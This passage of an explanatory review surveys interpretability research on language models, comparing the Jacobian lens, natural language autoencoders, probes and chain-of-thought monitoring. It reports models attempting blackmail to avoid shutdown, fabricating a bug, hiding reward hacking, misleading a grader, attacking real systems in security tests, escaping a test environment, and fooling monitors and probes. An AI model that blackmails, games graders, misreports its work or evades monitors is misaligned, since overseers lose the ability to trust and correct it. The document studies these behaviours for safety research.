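An earlier alternative, the tuned lens, has a similar problem. It uses a matrix at each layer, trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer as soon as it can be guessed from the activations. The Jacobian lens is worse at predicting the next token than either older method. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see the steps before the answer.

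### The fourth planet from the sun

Newport's example of the planet's colour came from this work. In successive layers, the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but in earlier ones it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards, on a scale where the last layer is 100.

A list containing "Mars" looks convincing to anyone who already knows the answer. To test whether the answer depends on it, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of the activation lies along the directions for "Mars" and "Earth", exchange the two amounts, and leave everything else alone. With invented vectors of three numbers:

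Mars = (1, 0, 0)

Earth = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

before = 3 × Mars + 0.5 × Earth + (0, 0, 5) = (3.3, 0.4, 5)

after = 0.5 × Mars + 3 × Earth + (0, 0, 5) = (2.3, 2.4, 5)

The third number, which represents the rest of the activation, does not change. The later layers process the altered vector, and the model answers "blue".

Similarly, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues also tried 50 questions with an unstated middle step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer matched the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

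Swapping the middle step, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answer, "8", directly. This makes it unlikely that the first swap just inserts a new answer because the direction for "spider" contains a little of the direction for "8", since both swaps should then work at the same layers. Nanda thinks the difference also makes it unlikely that a general "Frenchness" in the activations combines with "capital city" to give "Paris" in a single step, without the model first identifying the country. But when Nanda and two students repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts.

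The swaps also fail fairly often. In a further test, the researchers made the same swap, such as China for France, in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly before the swap, and number swaps did especially badly. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or its representation of them may not match the lens's directions.

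### A small part of the activation with a large effect

At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of the lens's directions are active above chance. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a few such directions can rebuild. This component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, which means that most of the variation between activations has to do with other things, such as syntax and bookkeeping. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, warns against reading the figure as 10% of the model's dimensions or information.

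To find out how much this component matters, the researchers needed a representation of the unstated middle step that did not come from the lens. They averaged the activations over several prompts that implied the same thing, such as China, in different ways. They then split this average into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

| Part swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
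|---|---|
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space component held at its original values | 6% |

The J-space component made up only about 10–15% of the variance in these representations. The rest had some effect, mostly by changing the J-space component in later layers.

Many tasks don't depend on the J-space component. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" was on the lens's list in both cases, so a word's presence on the list doesn't by itself show that the output depends on it.

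The lens can also miss a computation completely. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, as in the earlier study of line breaks, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. But when the researchers asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. Someone using only the lens would not have found the attention heads and curves that the line-break study traced.

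Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the component more generally by removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to output next. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, find answers in a passage, classify sentiment and judge whether a sentence was grammatical, with little or no loss. It did much worse at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding shift ciphers and writing sonnets, scoring well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. On questions with an unstated middle step, the heaviest suppression reduced accuracy almost to zero. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

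The tasks the model could still do are mostly easier, so general damage to the model may explain part of this pattern. The experiment with the Spanish passage is better evidence that the component has a specific role, because the swap changed some outputs but not others.

### Words about tests and tricks

In a scenario that Anthropic uses to test its models, an assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens listed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens related to tests and fakery, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

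The model still refused in the great majority of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was at most one reason for its good behaviour. Nanda finds this experiment less reliable than the single-answer swaps. Removing the direction for a word makes the model less likely to write that word, and its earlier text affects what it writes next. The change in behaviour might come from the missing sentence about a test rather than from anything the model left unwritten.

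Nanda still expects a real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the 180 original runs, even in the roughly 52 where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce the later blackmail rate of 7%, the model should have attempted blackmail in about four of those 52. This estimate is rough because the rate probably varied between the six versions of the prompt.

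Other cases rely on the lens's lists alone. After failing to find a bug in some code, Claude Opus 4.6 decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model's reasoning changed direction and "fake" at the verb "add", before the text contained any word about deception. Researchers also trained a model to exploit known biases in its scoring system and to hide this. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" even at the start of that model's answer to "What is 17 times 23?".

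The last result impressed Nanda, who adds that such special training can make a model represent the training topic almost all the time. Nanda recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In a comment on Nanda's review, a reader reported using the lens to detect when a smaller Qwen model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens did slightly better than a classifier based on word frequencies, but by less than the margin the reader had set in advance.

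Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prediction of their account. If a model's unspoken reasoning uses representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when questioned should also change what it does when nobody asks. They took conversations in which someone interrupts a task and asks the model to reflect, and trained Haiku 4.5 only on the reflections. They then asked for progress reports, without asking for reflection, in cases where an agent had fabricated a bug. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 (admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents it as real).

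Removing the lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score again, to 0.22, and left the original model's at 0.25. In a second test, on models with secret instructions to deceive a user, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement. Nanda liked the experiment but thought various other theories of how models work could have motivated it.

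### Is it a workspace?

The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which many specialised brain processes work separately but make a small amount of information available to all of them at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space component has a similar function, since many different computations can use the same representation of France.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare the model's workspace with the brain's. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, and they see many parallels. But 25 active concepts seemed to them too many for a bottleneck, since people can hold about three or four items in working memory. They also expected information to enter a workspace all at once or not at all, which the first draft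 of the paper they were commenting on had not shown. A brain also has loops that can sustain a thought, whereas a forward pass goes through the layers only once.

Gurnee and colleagues added experiments partly in response. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were detectable at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly the whole category was detectable after a few words, including animals it had not yet read. The 25 directions therefore seem to represent far fewer separate ideas. In another experiment, they replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' vectors. The activations in early layers varied smoothly with the blend, but from about layer 38 they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these results suggest a limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the limits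 resemble those in people.

Elie, in *J-space, open models*, reports a less favourable result. By Elie's own account, an AI agent did most of the work and Elie is not an expert in the field, so the findings need checking. They confirm, in open models, that the layers fall into an early, a middle and a late block. But if the middle layers kept information available for later use, a small change to their activations should affect the output for longer than a change elsewhere. In 128-token passages the effect seemed to level off, but in 4,096-token passages it kept fading, and it faded more slowly for changes to the early layers than for changes to the middle ones.

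This counts against a literal reading of "workspace". It is a weaker objection to Gurnee and colleagues' account, because they point out that a transformer doesn't need to keep information active. Attention can retrieve it from an earlier position when it becomes relevant.

Little of this affects whether internal activations explain outputs. Nanda regards the main finding as strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use, and the lens as a rough way to read those results. The replications are encouraging for that narrower claim. Nanda's group reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen using only 25 passages to compute J. The article *J-Space* describes a test of the lens on Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens found "spider"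 only after layer 26.

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. In the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain no such content or the lens fails to read it. They also can't make sense of some lists from later layers.

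The lens can miss a lot because it is restricted to single tokens, as an example from Qwen shows. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", and Nanda's group saw these phrases in the lens when the model read ambiguous text, such as a line that might be from a poem. Pushing the activations away from these phrases made Qwen worse at working out the context. The finding is preliminary, but the group would probably have missed it with an English vocabulary.

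### Describing an activation in sentences

Natural language autoencoders avoid the single-token problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser receives an activation, in place of one word's vector in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces

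loss = average of |h − R(description)|²

where h is the activation and R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The researchers report quality as

1 − loss ÷ (error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gave an error of 1 and the descriptions reduced it to 0.3, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

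Copies of the model can't do this at first. The verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut ordinary passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained both copies on the resulting pairs of activations and summaries, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning began. The verbaliser therefore starts out imitating another model's guesses about what an activation might contain, and they acknowledge that this training introduces unknown biases.

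The reconstructor lets researchers test a description by editing it. In the carrot couplet, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

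That edit named the new rhyme, so it may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, the user asked for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit named no possible answer. This is better evidence that the description captured something the choice depended on. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

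### English questions answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This suggests that the word did not cause the switch to Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the answer long before the answer began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

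The model seemed to treat the user as someone whose first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

This case gives some support to the statistical view, since the cause was in the training text. But nobody had thought to look there until the descriptions suggested what to look for. The researchers could also check the suggestion without relying on the autoencoder, which makes this stronger evidence than a plausible description alone.

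Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked another case with an attribution graph. They rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The graph supported this, since features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the question. Words about deception appeared in the descriptions only at the misreported answer, so the researchers don't think the model had planned to deceive anyone.

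### Unstated belief in being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that a model treats a conversation as a test without writing that it does. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description for each token, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. They also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

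According to monkfrom.earth, a blog that summarises Anthropic's announcement, the rate was 26% on problems from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude's website. These percentages are not the probability that the model "believes" it is in a test. With 50 descriptions per response, even one false alarm per thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of responses. The method can also miss cases. In the blackmail scenario, the model openly wrote about a test in more responses than the method flagged, because the 50 tokens often came from other parts of a long answer.

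The comparisons are more informative than the percentages. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to sound like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. When they pushed the activations towards or away from a representation of being tested, the rate rose or fell accordingly. We would expect both results if the descriptions reflect something in the activations.

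### Why a description can be false

The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable. If the verbaliser wrote "coffee" for every activation about Korean history and the reconstructor learned the same code, the loss would be just as low. In early trials without the starting summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. The summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from normal text keep the descriptions in ordinary language.

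Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions can still contain false details. A description of a text on Korean history might name a particular king whom the text never mentions. The name could still help the reconstructor because it indicates the right country and period. The researchers found false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. Deleting a false but related claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, which fits this explanation, although the effect was noisy.

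Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also right more often. Researchers could find these patterns only because they could compare the claims with the text. A claim that the model suspects a trick cannot be checked this way, and nobody has shown that the same rules of thumb apply to it.

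### Descriptions that only restate the input

A true description may also reveal nothing new about the model. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier methods in which one model describes another's activations. They define privileged information as information that is available from a model's internals but not from its input.

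They used questions such as which currency the United States has. One method, LIT, trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. Another, Patchscopes, copies an activation into a model without extra training. For comparison, they gave the same kind of model only the original text. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
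|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activations, with training (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation, without training (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Access to the activations gave no advantage on average. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and answered the questions from that reconstruction. When the reconstruction used all the activations from a layer, the answers were as accurate as LIT's. In another test, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the describing model rather than in the model under study.

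This objection applies more to a natural language autoencoder than to the Jacobian lens, which is a fixed matrix for each layer and has no knowledge to fill gaps with. For example, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script despite instructions not to, and defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader, but a person who read the script might have guessed the same.

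Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full text would probably score well on most of their tests, which they use mainly to compare stages of training. They speculate that a verbaliser with a single activation has less to infer from than a model with the whole conversation, and they also argue that nobody has prompted the verbaliser with a leading question. The better reply comes from cases where the text would have suggested something else, or nothing. For example, a reader of the vodka prompt would have had no reason to expect Russian before that word appeared.

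Outsiders can now run such tests, since Neuronpedia offers natural language autoencoders for open models. A good test needs a verbaliser that doesn't share the studied model's peculiarities, and the published cases don't use one. For the model with the hidden aim of exploiting its scoring system, the descriptions sometimes named an invented Oxford study from the model's training data. The autoencoder's own training text did not include that study, but the verbaliser had started as a copy of the model and so already had the information in its weights. The verbaliser could therefore have supplied the name itself, which hardly matters when checking whether the model has a hidden aim but matters a great deal when checking whether the study played any part in a particular answer.

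## Whether internals tell us more than outputs and written reasoning do

Studying activations takes a lot of work and requires access to a model's weights. Testing the model on more prompts, questioning it, or reading its chain of thought is easier. Supporting the instrumental view therefore requires a direct comparison between what these methods reveal and what internals reveal. Few such comparisons exist, despite the large amount of research on internals.

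### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was no longer trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that this goal still felt far out of reach, though they did not call it useless or ask others to give it up. Their team would now work on problems that matter directly for the safety of very capable AI and judge its progress by "proxy tasks", which have measurable results and on which success should be good evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

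Part of the reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 working on. The team measured progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what the improvement meant, or how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. It learned more by testing the features on specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this mostly turned out to be false. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

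These results are evidence against using autoencoder features for classification, but the features may still be real. An autoencoder discards part of each activation, so a classifier that relies on it may lose information that an ordinary probe can use.

The team now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those have failed. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations to change what it does. Prompting and reading the chain of thought need no access to internals.

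Their main example of a useful result is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the model did nothing misaligned in 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some simply by comparing a sentence that introduces a scenario as fictional with one that introduces it as real. When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and for some directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

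If the true rate without steering had been 8%, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 independent scenarios would have been about one in 4,000, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. But most settings gave rates between 0 and 5%, so quoting only the highest rate exaggerates the typical effect. Even at that rate, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so about 11% of the time.

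People also disagree about what the experiment showed. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that Sonnet 4.5 was deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Steering can't distinguish between these explanations, because removing the suspicion should increase misbehaviour under either one. The model's perfect score was already doubtful because its text mentioned tests so often. Steering its internals added an estimate of how it would behave if it were less suspicious, which would have been hard to get by reading more of its answers.

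In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods. This supports the instrumental view but does little to show that a detailed map of the model is needed.

One critic of the new policy, commenting on the DeepMind post, argued that nobody can say in advance what the most important discoveries will be good for, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its uses before they had a theory. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that studying internals takes extra work, but the policy judges it against methods that don't require that work. The policy therefore keeps whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that natural language autoencoders fail by both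 standards, since one can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

I think this complaint holds for explanation but not for usefulness. The discovery that a small network adds numbers on a circle explained how the network worked. It would be odd to call that discovery a failure because it didn't beat a rival method at a practical task. But anyone who claims that internals are more useful than outputs has to compare the two.

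Anthropic's interpretability team described its own change of direction on 3 December 2026. Lindsey wants most of the team's research to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't write about, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. DeepMind's team emphasised how little its ambitious work had achieved, while Lindsey puts more weight on the growing demand for interpretability, because outputs and written reasoning may reveal less about newer models than about older ones.

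### Why internal findings need behavioural tests

The philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that we often can't tell what an internal finding means until we have tested the model's behaviour in many different settings.

Researchers look for a model's beliefs by giving it sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", then training a probe to tell the true ones from the false ones using the model's activations alone. Success on new sentences doesn't by itself show that the model represents truth, or that it believes what it represents as true. One early probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on sentences containing "not".

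Later research suggested that models use two directions for truth. One works for all statements, and the other depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. A simplified version shows how a good probe could fail:

activation = t × g + t × s × p

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction is g, and the one that depends on negation is p. Suppose they are perpendicular and both have length 1. For affirmative statements the activation is t × (g + p), so a probe trained only on those will naturally read along g + p. These are its readings:

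| Statement | Activation | Reading along g + p |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | g + p | 2 |
| False, affirmative | −g − p | −2 |
| True, negated | g − p | 0 |
| False, negated | −g + p | 0 |

The probe works perfectly on the kind of sentence it was trained on but is useless on the other kind. Henry mentions a similar case from 2021, in which a neuron in BERT seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tested it on a different dataset.

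A better choice of sentences can fix that problem. Friedman and Duede are more worried about alternatives that no list of true and false sentences would rule out. A probe for truth might instead be detecting whether experts widely believe a statement. Or the model might *accept* a statement without believing it, as a lawyer may proceed on the assumption that a client is innocent. Acceptances also guide behaviour and have to be consistent with one another, so they would pass many of the tests researchers use for beliefs. Philosophers hold that a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same in different contexts, while an acceptance depends on what is at stake. To find out which one a system has, researchers must vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what it does.

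That is a good argument against relying on a probe alone, but not for relying on outputs alone. Researchers can record activations in the same varied settings, and a model that behaves the same way in all of them could still have any of several reasons for doing so. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine tools for inspecting internals with much tougher behavioural tests. Their distinction between belief and acceptance also has a practical use, since companies have recently had to ask whether a model believed what it wrote.

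### Predicting which correct answers will hold up

Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is a cleaner test, because the model's later outputs show whether the prediction was right. In the study of 270 small models trained on parentheses, the effect of disabling a component on familiar inputs poorly predicted the effect of disabling it on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues were more optimistic in a 2025 conference paper, whose title states that internal causal mechanisms "robustly predict" language models' behaviour on new kinds of input.

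*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad, describes a competition designed to test this on difficult mathematics. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model would still be right if the problem changed slightly. That should depend on whether the model used sound reasoning or a shortcut that happened to work.

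One problem gives the three side lengths of a triangle, defines some further points, and asks for m + n, where m/n is a particular length in the figure. Mathematicians working with the organisers have written a short program that computes the right answer for any permitted side lengths, so the organisers can produce as many versions as they like. They label a model's success not robust if it gets most of the altered versions wrong. With 150 problems for training, 30 for the final test and at least eight models, there should be about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Half of the problems have never been on the internet, which makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answers.

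The organisers tried two simple methods on an open model with eight billion weights:

| Method | Accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | |
| Probe on the last token of the problem, at the best layer | 58% | ±7.5 points |
| Classifier using the model's confidence as it writes its reasoning | 69% | ±10.1 points |

The probe beats guessing by barely more than its margin of error, and its score is probably slightly inflated because the best layer was chosen afterwards. The confidence signals may do better because they come from the model's attempt to solve the problem, while the probe uses activations from before the model has written anything. The margins of error overlap, though, so this difference could be noise.

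Neither method explains how the model solved the problem. The figures show that activations and confidence contain some information about robustness, but this is a much weaker result than identifying whether the model's method of reasoning was sound. The figures also omit an important alternative, which is to have a person or another model read the written solution and look for weak steps. Štefánik and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough to predict robustness.

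They plan a third baseline, closer to the statistical view, that would trace the answer back to the training data and estimate how much the model relied on memorisation. If it beat the methods that read internals, that would be good evidence that training text predicts this kind of failure better than activations do.

Giving a model altered versions of a problem is also a simpler way to find out whether it will solve them, and it is how the organisers get their labels. Inspecting internals would be most useful where nobody can write the altered versions, or where a failure on one of them would do serious harm.

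### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers have also compared methods by training a secret objective into a model and asking other people to find it. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a summary of recent safety papers, describes an early-2025 exercise in which teams had different levels of access. One team could not use sparse-autoencoder features but could read the training data and sample from the model without restrictions. It found the objective by starting the model's answer with what looked like private notes about what not to mention, then letting the model continue. A team with only ordinary access through an interface failed.

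One team succeeded without reading activations, but the comparison doesn't show that outputs are enough. That team had the training data and could write part of the model's replies itself, which many commercial services don't allow. Much of the difference came from these other kinds of access, so the exercise didn't simply compare internals with behaviour.

A later analysis compared eight techniques and found that searching the training data and examining autoencoder features worked best. The researchers already knew the answer, which matters because keyword searches only worked if one knew what to look for. Having the model speak as another character also showed promise, and it requires no access to internals. The character would share the assistant's knowledge but might not try to hide it.

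A planted objective is probably easier to find than one that arises by accident, because somebody wrote the training examples that produced it. When Anthropic investigated biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, it searched models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but these did not become more common as training went on. A method that relies on finding the training documents responsible for a behaviour would have found little in this case.

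### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading a model's written reasoning is often the quickest way to learn why the model did something, and it can also catch serious problems early. After AI agents broke out of a security test at OpenAI in July 2026, the company reported that its usual monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the worst of the incident. Henry, who builds probes, agrees that this supports monitoring written reasoning, but points out that reading it is not the same as reading what the model computes.

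But newer models seem to rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do more of a calculation within each forward pass can reach the same answer with fewer written steps, which leaves a reader less to check. The Claude result doesn't show how much reasoning the model leaves out in ordinary use, because it only covers what the model can do without writing its reasoning out.

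Test results are also hard to interpret when a model treats the situation as a test. Anthropic recreated one of its 2026 incidents in a simulation and tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, but in every case they first stated that the environment was simulated. That statement was correct, so it is hard to know what they would have done on a real system. More tests of the same kind won't settle this, because the models may treat those as tests too.

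Written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic checked whether some of its newer monitors, which read chains of thought after the event, would have caught the incidents it was investigating. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's argument that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. This doesn't necessarily justify turning to internals, since the cyber classifiers that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents.

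Probes can also be made to fail. Henry cites work in which Bailey and colleagues reduced the share of real cases a probe detected to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that most techniques for studying internals do not yet work well on the behaviours that matter most today, which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of thought.

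A weak probe may still be worth having if it fails in different cases from the other monitors. Henry quotes Nanda making this argument. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20% of serious incidents and a probe misses 60%. If their failures are independent, only 12% of incidents will get past both. But if the probe catches only incidents that the first monitor would have caught anyway, 20% will still get past both. How much a probe adds therefore depends on how its failures overlap with the other monitor's, as well as on its own accuracy.

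### What investigators learned from Anthropic's models

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but because of a mistake in the set-up, they did. Anthropic's first report in July had suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that the models kept writing that they were. In the later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

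For the incident involving Mythos 5, the investigators used several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in 1% of actions |
| Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence alone | Judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Follow-up questions | Admitted possible real harm in 13% of answers, or 27% if told that the answer was private |
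| Rerunning the model with altered evidence | Signs of reality changed what it wrote much more than what it did |
| Template lens | Words of doubt at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a comparison |
| Natural language autoencoder | Suggested that the environment was real in 19% of the actions where the model called it simulated |

The first two rows cast doubt on the model's account. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when it saw each piece separately, but it almost never drew the same conclusion during the incident. Soon after the model committed to a plan, up to 88% of its answers to the follow-up questions acknowledged possible real-world effects. That share later fell almost to zero, then jumped to about 40% after the program replaced the long transcript with a shorter version for the second time. This suggests that the accumulated text partly caused the decline.

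Questioning the model also had problems, because its answers depended on the wording and sometimes contradicted each other. Anthropic points out that two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of what the model believes. When the model admitted a small chance of real harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

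The most informative experiments changed something at a chosen point in a run and reran the model from there. At one such point, adding technical signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead with its action in about 45% of runs, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live reduced that share to zero, and in 22% of the runs with that statement, the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

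This is close to the kind of test that Friedman and Duede recommend. If the model had acted simply because it believed the systems were simulated, strong evidence against that belief should have changed its behaviour. The evidence mostly didn't, so "simulated" may have worked more like an assumption the model had adopted for the task. But the unambiguous statement did stop the original plan, so what the model took to be real also mattered.

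Another rerun suggested that the model carried on partly because it had already started. Investigators inserted a reminder to stay within the task's scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time, and without a reminder it never stopped. All of this required access to the model and a copy of the transcript, but not to activations.

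The internal evidence pointed in the same direction but was much weaker. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a collection of text. Where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored slightly higher than in the comparison (11.6% against 8.2%), though it wrote no such words. A list of single words also doesn't show what the doubt was about.

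The natural language autoencoder gave more specific descriptions. Of 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had descriptions indicating that something was real, with nothing in the surrounding text to suggest it. However, the part of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions begins as a copy of the model under study, and separate copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the same evidence to be real. The copy may therefore have drawn its own conclusion from information about the environment in the activation, even if the original model never did. The 19% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same descriptions appear when the environment really is simulated.

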